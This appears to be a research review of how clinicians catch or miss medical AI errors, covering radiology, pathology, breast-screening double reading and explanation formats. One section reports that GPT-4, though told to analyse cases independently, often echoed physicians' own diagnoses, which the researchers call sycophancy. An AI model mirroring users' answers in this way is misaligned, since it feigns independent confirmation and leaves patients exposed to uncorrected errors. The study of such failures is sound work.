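| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

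Judging first raised the catch rate (lower row) by four points, but the standard errors are 2% and 4%, so the true difference could be zero or in the other direction. It also made the radiologists slightly worse when the AI was right, which was far more often. If the AI is wrong about 60 of every 1,000 findings, as this one was overall, radiologists who judged first correct about two more of its errors per 1,000 findings, but they get about 19 more findings wrong on which the AI was right.

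Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the AI's error rate, e. Using the percentages in the table:

change in accuracy from judging first = 4e − 2(1 − e) percentage points

Judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. If correcting one AI error were worth ten times as much as avoiding one mistake on a case the AI got right, judging first would be worthwhile once the AI's error rate exceeded about 5%. Because the data come from so few radiologists, these break-even points are only illustrations, but they show how a workflow can help clinicians catch more AI errors while lowering their overall accuracy.

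The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one, the AI-first group reported it 67% of the time and the AI-second group 65%. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may already look so carefully for life-threatening problems that an AI's flag adds little. If so, requiring a first judgement mainly protects against errors with milder consequences.

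Judging first also did not lead the radiologists to treat disagreement with the AI as a warning. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's answer first wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. These rates varied widely, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, a radiologist who has already settled on an answer may not see the AI's disagreement as a reason to consult a colleague.

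Radiologists who judged the image before seeing the AI's answer took about as long as those who saw the AI's answer first, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189. However, individual radiologists differed so much that a modest delay could have gone undetected.

### Average scores with a more accurate AI

Language models can list diagnoses with arguments for them, which gives clinicians more to weigh than a red triangle does. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 with instructions to analyse the case independently, then set out where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with a comment on each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Two physicians marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed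 next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

In one trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who first answered using only conventional resources, such as medical websites, scored 75% on those answers and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, though the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would most affect a patient.

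The AI alone averaged 87%. When an AI is this good, a workflow that makes clinicians defer to it more will tend to raise their scores, as Liu and colleagues' review also suggested. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's answers or report results separately for the answers it got wrong. Their trial therefore measures average accuracy and can't show which order helps clinicians catch a larger share of the AI's errors.

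The AI-second group's scores come closest to showing harm. After seeing the AI's analysis, these physicians improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12. Some of the 12 may have followed bad advice. But physicians who recognised and ignored bad advice would have kept the same score, as would those with nothing to correct, so the scores can't be used to count how often physicians caught the AI's errors. The AI-first group gave no unaided answers for comparison, so errors induced by the AI can't be identified in individual cases.

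One physician in the AI-first group did catch an error. The AI said a patient had a fever, and the physician pointed out that the case didn't say so. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. Seeing the AI's answer first didn't stop this physician from checking a simple fact against the case, but a mistaken judgement about which disease best fits the facts would be harder to refute.

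### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The AI-second workflow in this trial had an unexpected weakness because physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI often repeated them. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI answered second, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. As a baseline, the team compared the same kind of physicians' lists with analyses the AI had produced before seeing any, and all three diagnoses matched in only 3% of cases. The recommended next steps also overlapped completely more often when the AI answered second (52% versus 24%).

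The AI had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues attribute the repetition to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly.

Comparing the two answers exposes fewer errors when the AI repeats the physician's answer. Suppose physicians misdiagnose 20 of 100 patients, and an AI working alone would have suggested something different for 16 of them. If the AI instead repeats the physician's answer for half of those 16, only eight disagreements remain. For the other eight patients, the wrong diagnosis appears to have been confirmed independently, so the physician has less reason to doubt it than if the AI had given no opinion.

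The comparison may overstate the problem. It covered only two of the six cases. The AI also listed five diagnoses while physicians gave three, so it could repeat all of theirs and still add two. Another language model judged whether the diagnoses matched. Even so, the gap between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss.

Developers can prevent this without changing what the clinician does. The AI can analyse the case before the clinician begins, or without access to the clinician's notes, and the system can hide the result until the clinician has recorded an answer. Software that receives only an image already works this way, and the experiments on heart sounds and dogs' X-rays also fixed the AI's answers in advance. A chatbot lacks this protection when a doctor consults it by typing in a suspected diagnosis. In 10% of AI-second cases, the AI also left out the summary of agreements and disagreements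 meant to prompt the physicians to reconsider.

### Overturned judgements and time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI's mistakes overturn initially correct judgements. The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's figure on the screen. The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test.

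In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side of the 25% line alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the AI's advice corrected an earlier mistake. On average, the estimates were still closer to the true percentages with AI than without it. A hospital that looked only at the average error would therefore see an improvement, but miss that the AI's advice moved slightly more estimates to the wrong side of the line than to the correct side.

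The denominator of the 7% includes all the estimates for which the AI was right, so subtracting the 7% from one doesn't give the catch rate. Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and one who said 24% might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so they can't separate this ordinary inconsistency from the AI's effect.

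To estimate the AI's pull, the team modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The weight participants gave the AI's advice fell to 0.30 when the AI was further from the truth than they had been, and rose to 0.74 when it was closer. They showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, but still moved towards advice that made their estimates worse. Part of this apparent ability could come from the two-week gap, since a second attempt after an unusually poor estimate is likely to be better even without advice.

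Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images. The AI's answer led them to abandon a correct judgement equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280 estimates each. But the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without the limit. Participants also gave the AI more weight with the limit, 0.48 compared with 0.41. The difference in error size is uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each condition, and a countdown only roughly reproduces the pressure of a day with too many specimens. The results suggest that clinicians rely more on the AI when they are hurried, which is also when a hospital would find it hardest to insist on an independent judgement.

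In the second round, participants saw the AI's figure together with the image, two weeks after making their own estimate, so the study did not test the AI-second workflow. A pathologist who had just given an answer might be more reluctant to abandon it, as the veterinary radiologists were.

### When the order helps

The most favourable evidence for judging first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues). Physicians who received the AI's advice after making a diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it with the clinical information, and better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers asked physicians to think aloud, and found that those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning.

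That engagement may explain why these physicians resolved disagreements better than the participants who listened to heart sounds. The heart-sound AI only labelled recordings "normal" or "abnormal", so participants had no reasoning to dispute and could question only its advertised accuracy. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more careful than usual.

Whether judging first helps also depends on the difficulty of the case. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, with the AI's answer shown either before or after they made their own judgement. The paper reports that judging first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on difficult ones, because experts resisted an AI that contradicted a diagnosis they had already made. Seeing the AI's answer first reduced this resistance but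 risked automation bias on simpler cases. Experts most need to consider the AI's view on difficult cases, because their first judgement is least likely to be right there.

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer is most useful when clinicians can usually solve the case alone, when the AI's errors are frequent or serious enough to justify losing some of its good advice, and when the AI hasn't seen the clinician's answer. Someone other than the original clinician may need to settle disagreements with the AI, since some clinicians give up correct answers and others defend wrong ones. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a suggestion that the AI should respond to the clinician's first answer by pointing out other conditions to consider. This would avoid presenting the disagreement as a choice between two answers.

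Recording clinicians' first judgements also lets the hospital count how often those judgements differ from the AI's, which it can't do in an AI-first workflow. A jump in disagreement from 30% to 80% of cases would be obvious on a chart even if no individual clinician noticed it. The hospital would still have to find out whether the AI, the clinicians or the patients had changed.

### The trial that is missing

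No experiment described here compares answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, with planted errors at a realistic rate, among clinicians who can do the task well alone. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In that experiment, 153 primary care physicians each assessed 12 photographs of skin conditions, and the AI was set up to be wrong about two or three of them. Some physicians answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The others saw it first, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden, so that both groups made two rounds of decisions.

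Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy. Wrong advice also had little effect on them. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but without AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Since most had no correct answer for the AI to overturn, the experiment had little chance of detecting harm from wrong advice.

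Xu and colleagues did find signs of greater deference when physicians saw the AI's answer first. They classed physicians as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Among physicians who received explanations written by a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first group. Each of the experiment's eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. The label also covers physicians who simply didn't know the answers. If physicians had ignored the AI completely and been right 11.5% of the time, nearly three-quarters of them would still have missed all two or three of the cases the AI got wrong. This result is too weak to support the conclusion in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking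 for themselves first".

A decisive trial would use clinicians who are good at the task and an AI that errs about as often as real products do. It would report the catch rate and the share of correct AI answers that clinicians reject, separately for those who judge the case before seeing the AI's answer and those who see the answer first. It would also report how a comparable group does on the same cases without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, the trial would need about 385 AI errors in each group. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that means about 7,700 readings per group, and more after accounting for differences between clinicians. Schlicker and colleagues collected 960 per group, and got a usable number of errors only by making the AI wrong half of the time.

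## Whether a second reader stays independent

A clinician who sees the AI's answer after judging a case has to settle any disagreement alone, and some give up correct answers. Breast screening programmes that read every mammogram twice send disagreements to an arbitrator or a panel instead, and an AI can be one of the two readers. Double reading finds more cancers only if the readers miss different ones and the arbitrator or panel upholds the correct findings in dispute.

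### What two readers add

Suppose each of two readers finds 70 of 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both find 49, just one of them finds another 42, and both miss nine. If the same faint cancers tend to defeat both readers, they might both find 60, split on 20 and both miss 20. A second reader adds cancers only through the cases on which the two disagree, and then only if the arbitrator sides with the reader who was right:

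cancers recalled = cancers both readers flag + cancers one reader flags × share the arbitrator keeps

If an arbitrator keeps 90% of these findings, the total is about 87 cancers if the misses are unrelated and 78 if they overlap. If the arbitrator keeps only half, the total is 70 in both cases, the same number one reader would have found alone.

Arbitration spares healthy women unnecessary tests, but it also dismisses some correct findings, even when no AI is involved. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the first reader found 63.5% of cancers and the full double-reading process found 74.0%. Among the women whose mammograms went to arbitration, arbitrators cleared 52.5% of those who were healthy and recalled 91.2% of those with cancer, missing about one in eleven.

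### When only the AI raises a flag

Arbitrators may treat an AI's flag differently from a colleague's. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. A flag from any of the three sent the mammogram to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results.

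| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

At these rates, a panel reviewing 1,000 mammograms flagged by one radiologist recalls 142 women and finds about five cancers. For 1,000 mammograms flagged only by the AI, it recalls 46 women and finds about ten cancers. Panels were also more likely to recall a woman when two radiologists had flagged her mammogram than when one radiologist and the AI had, although cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled in the second group.

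Dembrower and colleagues conclude that radiologists rely less on the AI than on each other, and that screening programmes may get less from AI as a result. If they are right, panels are discarding correct AI flags, which is the opposite of automation bias, and these discarded flags don't show up as AI errors.

The percentages don't prove it, because they describe only the women whom the panels recalled. Suppose that a panel sees 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and recalls 46 who have an obvious abnormality and a 22% chance of cancer. If the other 954 each have a 0.5% chance, the panel has missed about five cancers and was probably right not to recall them. If they each have a 3% chance, nearly as high as that of women recalled after only one radiologist flagged them, it has missed about 29. The table would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow the women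 who were not recalled and count the cancers that appear later, which Dembrower and colleagues plan to do. They also acknowledge that the AI may have flagged signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, in which case the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust.

Two other programmes offer a partial check. In the Scottish evaluation, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed 1,345 mammograms that only the AI had flagged for recall. They recalled 55 of the women (4.1%), and 11 of these had cancer (20%), which is very close to the Swedish result. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women in Germany. By subtraction from their totals, 861 mammograms went to the consensus meeting because of the AI alone. The meeting recalled 149 of these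 women (17%), and ten of those recalled had cancer (7%).

For every 1,000 flags raised only by the AI, the panels found about ten cancers in Sweden, eight in Scotland and twelve in Germany. The German panel recalled women with these flags at roughly four times the rate of the other two, but found only slightly more cancers. This is some evidence against the idea that the Swedish panels were dismissing large numbers of detectable cancers. But the three programmes used different AI products and thresholds, so their flags may not be comparable.

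### Correct flags that arbitration lost

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) analysed 45,602 past mammograms from two London screening centres. They had the follow-up data that the Swedish analysis lacked, showing which women had developed cancer over the next 39 months. They compared the two original readers with the first reader paired with an AI made by Google, some of whose staff took part in the study. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

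The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration and the share still recalled after it.

| When the cancer was found | Two people: before and after | Person and AI: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

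When AI replaced the second reader, the process initially flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later. Arbitrators then dismissed about three-quarters of those flags. Across all 723 cancers, final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

The arbitrators had good reason to be strict. In the pairing with AI, they spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall and decided against recalling about 117 women with cancer, or one for every 33 healthy women spared. The cancers found later were also bound to be hard for people to detect, because the original readers had not recalled those women.

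Some of the AI's flags were right only by luck. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, and Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was on the mammogram for 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the AI had not marked that place. An arbitrator who looked where the AI pointed would have seen healthy tissue and correctly rejected the mark, missing the cancer elsewhere. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest examples of arbitrators rejecting a correct finding. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other places. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located one of them.

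*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 cancers diagnosed between screenings. The AI gave 27 of the 46 examinations an intermediate or high risk score, but in 11 of those 27 it marked the wrong place. Counting every flag on a woman with cancer as correct therefore exaggerates how much useful advice arbitrators reject.

### Counting the errors that readers share

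Arbitration can't correct a double fault in which both readers call a diseased patient healthy. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often double faults occur before adopting a language model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis and plan for each case unaided, and the hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information. Reviewers would score both sets of answers against a standard chosen in advance.

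| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, they would coincide in:

expected double faults = 9.5% × 7.5% ≈ 0.71% of cases

The audit finds that the AI and unaided clinicians are both wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Unaided clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases overall, but in 20% of the cases the AI gets wrong (15 of 75). A hospital that used the overall figure would expect its clinicians to get about seven of those 75 cases wrong, and would underestimate the number of shared errors by eight per thousand patients.

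Double faults are slightly easier to catch in open-ended diagnosis than in screening. If a patient has a blood clot in the lung, a clinician who suspects pneumonia and an AI that suggests heart failure are both wrong, but because they disagree, the case would go to the independent second clinician whom Amoei and colleagues recommend. In screening, the only choice is whether to recall the woman, so a clinician and an AI that are both wrong always agree.

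The audit has to be large because double faults are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if double faults exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors. In their example, this limit is about 8.5 double faults per 1,000 cases. The 15 observed have a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 25, so 1,000 cases are just enough to reject this model, but far too few to approve a good one. Even a model whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000, because chance variation would often leave the result inconclusive. By the same method, a 90% chance of passing requires roughly 40,000 cases, each with a reliable answer to score it against.

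Few hospitals could do this alone, and the limit may be too strict. Amoei and colleagues cite a software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests and failed on the same ones much more often than expected by chance. Two radiologists also share many misses. A hospital choosing between an AI and a second person needs to know which shares fewer errors with the first reader, and a comparison with perfect independence doesn't show that. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of a language model on its own cases.

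In screening, the audit also depends on long follow-up. Lehnen and colleagues knew only about the 115 cancers that the two readers or the AI had led them to. Any cancers that all three missed are absent from the data, so together they appear to have found 100%. The study can still show that the AI and the readers missed different kinds of cancer. All nine invasive cancers found only by the AI were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 others, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The count favours the AI, but a programme that replaced a human reader with it to gain those nine cancers might lose some of the more dangerous ones.

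### Which AI errors still reach a person

Where the AI is used in the screening process determines who has a chance to correct it. The table describes five placements that researchers have tested or simulated.

| Placement | Who looks when the AI misses a cancer | Who looks when the AI flags a healthy woman |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of two readers | One reader, plus an arbitrator if that reader flags it | One reader, plus an arbitrator if that reader disagrees |
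| AI decides whether one or two people read | Usually one reader | Two readers |
| AI clears low-risk cases alone | Nobody | At least one reader |
| AI checks after two people have read | Two readers, but no late review | Two readers, then senior readers |
| AI marks images, and a specialist reviews flags the first reader dismissed | One reader, who sees no mark on the cancer | One reader, plus a specialist if that reader doesn't recall |

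**Replacing one reader.** When the AI replaces a reader and misses a disease, the remaining reader has to find it and the arbitrator then has to agree:

catch rate for AI misses = share the reader flags × share of those flags the arbitrator keeps

If each figure is 60%, the catch rate is only 36%. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured this catch rate in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had each judged every photograph without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. The team paired the AI with one specialist and used another's recorded answer to settle disagreements, trying each combination in turn. Two of the four team members work for the company that makes the AI.

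The specialists corrected most of the AI's false alarms but a smaller share of its misses. For macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, they corrected 64% to 94% of the 358 false alarms, depending on the pairing, but only 3% to 30% of the 67 misses. For diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes, they corrected at least 90% of the false alarms and about half of the 37 misses.

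Automation bias can't explain these results, because nobody saw the AI's output. The specialists diagnosed macular degeneration in between 7.8% and 17.4% of photographs, when the true share was 14.2%. The two who diagnosed it least often left most of the AI's misses uncorrected and overruled many of its correct findings. With that pair, the process found 84.2% of the disease, about the same as the three specialists without AI (84.5%). With the two pairs that included the specialist who diagnosed it most often, it found 91.6% and 95.0%. A real arbitrator might do better, because someone who knows that a case is in dispute is likely to look harder.

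Researchers have also simulated replacing one of two readers with AI on 149,105 past examinations from the screening programme in Victoria, Australia. The change found 33 more cancers, avoided 354 unnecessary recalls and removed nearly half of the human readings, but increased third readings by 11.6%. The simulated arbitrators recalled 97.5% of women with cancer, the same rate as arbitrators in Victoria when two people had disagreed. The benefit lasted until the simulated arbitrators deferred to the AI in about 30% of disagreements. But they could err only by siding with the AI, whereas arbitrators in London missed cancers by overruling it, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

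In the MASAI trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also had the AI's help in detecting cancers. On Norwegian mammograms, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening and 45.0% of those diagnosed between screenings. Under the trial's rule, one radiologist instead of two would therefore have read the mammograms for about one in eight of the cancers that ordinary screening finds.

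The trial's final results are reassuring about the total number of cancers that screening does not find. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Over the next two years, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the double-reading group were diagnosed with a cancer that screening had not found. The ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI may not have reduced these cancers, but an increase of more than 18% is unlikely. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

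This is the strongest evidence that a programme can remove some human checks without harming women overall, but it doesn't measure how often the single radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk. Radiologists may have missed more of those cancers but found more among the high-scoring mammograms, which two of them read with the AI's help. The Australian simulation suggests the same trade-off. When the AI only chose the number of readers and didn't influence what they saw, the simulated programme found 35 fewer cancers than ordinary double reading. It matched double reading once readers used the AI to correct 15% of the decisions on which they disagreed with it.

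A Spanish team tested a process in which nobody reads the low-risk mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the study covered 31,301 women and that two-thirds of the examinations never reached a radiologist. More cancers were found overall, but no reader could catch those the AI missed in the unread examinations.

A US study of 577,742 examinations used AI at two points in breast cancer screening. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in an earlier analysis of the same deployment. A single radiologist read each mammogram with the AI's boxes around suspicious areas and its rating of overall suspicion, from minimal to high. If the radiologist decided against recall but the AI's score was above a set threshold, a breast imaging specialist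 reviewed the case. A specialist who agreed with the AI raised the case with the first radiologist, who made the final decision. Specialists reviewed 8.0% of examinations.

The process can catch a cancer that the AI flagged and the first radiologist dismissed. It doesn't help with a cancer that the AI misses, because a low score never triggers the review. The first radiologist also sees no box on that cancer, and readers in the earlier mammography experiments did worst in that situation. When the specialist does find something, the radiologist who already passed the mammogram as normal still makes the decision.

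Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 4.99 after it. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) report in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* that specialists found 4.47 cancers per 1,000 before and 4.76 after, a difference that could be due to chance.

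These figures compare two periods, not randomly assigned groups, and most of the team work for the company that sells the software. Louis and colleagues could not separate the effect of the boxes from that of the specialist review. Neither analysis had data on cancers diagnosed after a normal result, so the study shows that radiologists found more cancers, but not how often they missed a cancer that the AI had also missed.

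In the Scottish evaluation, the two readers finished before anyone saw the AI's output, so an AI miss could not mislead them and each woman still had her ordinary double reading. Reviewing the AI's flags afterwards raised the number of cancers found from 106 to 117 among 10,889 women. An arbitration panel had already discussed and dismissed four of the 11 extra cancers, which were recovered because the AI flagged them.

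The late check requires more work than the other placements because it adds readings and removes none. It increased the reading workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the reviews. They recalled fewer than 1% of the women in these short reviews and about 17% in reviews lasting one to two minutes. They may have been dismissing flags too fast, but easy cases also take less time, and in more than half of the dismissals the reviewers noted that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram.

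### When readers know that another check follows

Readers who keep their answers separate can still influence each other, because someone who expects a second check may take less care. According to Hall, McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the specialist review may have affected how often the US radiologists recalled women, though they could not measure this effect.

The Scottish readers also knew that the AI would check their work, and there is no sign that they relaxed. They found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the evaluation, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre, while recalling slightly fewer women. But the pandemic had delayed many screenings, which would have left more cancers to find, and readers may try harder when they know researchers are watching. A programme could test for relaxation by telling readers that the AI will check only a random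 selection of their mammograms, then comparing how many cancers they find on their own in the checked and unchecked groups.

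## Whether explanations, warnings and training expose wrong advice

Hospitals and developers also try measures that take less work than a second reader and leave the workflow unchanged, such as an explanation beside the AI's answer, a warning that the answer may be wrong, or a course on how AI systems fail. These measures can make clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's advice in general, or help them tell right advice from wrong.

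Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians accept 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If a warning makes them more suspicious of all its answers, both rates might fall by ten percentage points. They would then reject ten more wrong answers, but also 90 more correct ones. An explanation that exposes some of the errors might lower only the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 50% to 40%. Clinicians would again reject ten more wrong answers, but would still accept as many correct ones as before.

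A display can also make all of the AI's advice more persuasive. If the AI is usually right, clinicians then become more accurate overall but catch a smaller share of its errors.

### Heat maps

Some image-reading AI systems produce a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. If the AI reports pneumonia but the coloured area lies outside the lungs, the clinician has a reason to doubt the finding.

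Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether such explanations protect clinicians from a model that is systematically wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the study, which *JAMA* published in December 2023. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure from written histories, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. Without AI, they were 73% accurate. The table gives their accuracy with an ordinary model and with models the team had deliberately biased.

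| AI's predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and explanations recovered two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations raised accuracy about as much when the predictions were ordinary, so there is little sign that they exposed the bias. These figures are averages over three diagnoses and don't measure how often clinicians caught wrong predictions. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be systematically biased for particular groups of patients.

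A 2026 study led by the Milan radiologist Pesapane found a much larger benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with the category and a heat map. The team had shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.

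When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed 36.1% of the altered suggestions without the heat map and 17.8% with it. When they read the mammogram themselves first, they changed their reading to match the altered suggestion in 33.9% of cases without the heat map and 17.2% with it. They do not seem to have become suspicious of all the AI's suggestions, since their accuracy on mammograms with unaltered suggestions was 90.1% with the AI and heat map, compared with 86.2% without the AI.

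The heat map may have helped less than these figures suggest. The radiologists always saw it in the third round, after they had read every mammogram twice and had more experience of the AI's mistakes. The effect was also smaller after statistical adjustment. In the AI-first condition, the adjusted reduction in the odds of following wrong advice was 44%, compared with 62% from the raw counts.

How the team created the errors could also have made them unusually easy to spot. If it changed the category but kept the AI's original heat map, the two no longer matched. A radiologist might see a strongly coloured mass beside a category meaning "probably harmless". When an AI makes its own mistake, the same faulty calculation produces both the category and the heat map, so they are more likely to agree.

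The readers' expertise may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. Pesapane's readers specialised in the images they were judging, whereas Jabbour's were general hospital clinicians, who may find it harder to tell whether a coloured area on a chest X-ray makes sense. But the least experienced of Pesapane's radiologists benefited most from the heat map. In the AI-first condition, they followed 41.7% of the altered suggestions without it and 20.0% with it. This is weak evidence, because there were only two radiologists at each level of experience. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, so these rates don't predict how often radiologists would follow bad advice in ordinary screening.

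### Explanations in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which a clinician can check against the facts of the case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's answers with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

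Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

The team also measured how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's. The ranges in the table show how this share varied depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. For the list, the figures refer to the top-ranked diagnosis.

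| Format | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses far less often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave the list, but they accepted them just as rarely when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a plain diagnosis must therefore have come mostly from something other than radiologists rejecting more wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it had to reason step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its correct answers when they came with reasoning. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it disappeared when they compared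 only the cases on which the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

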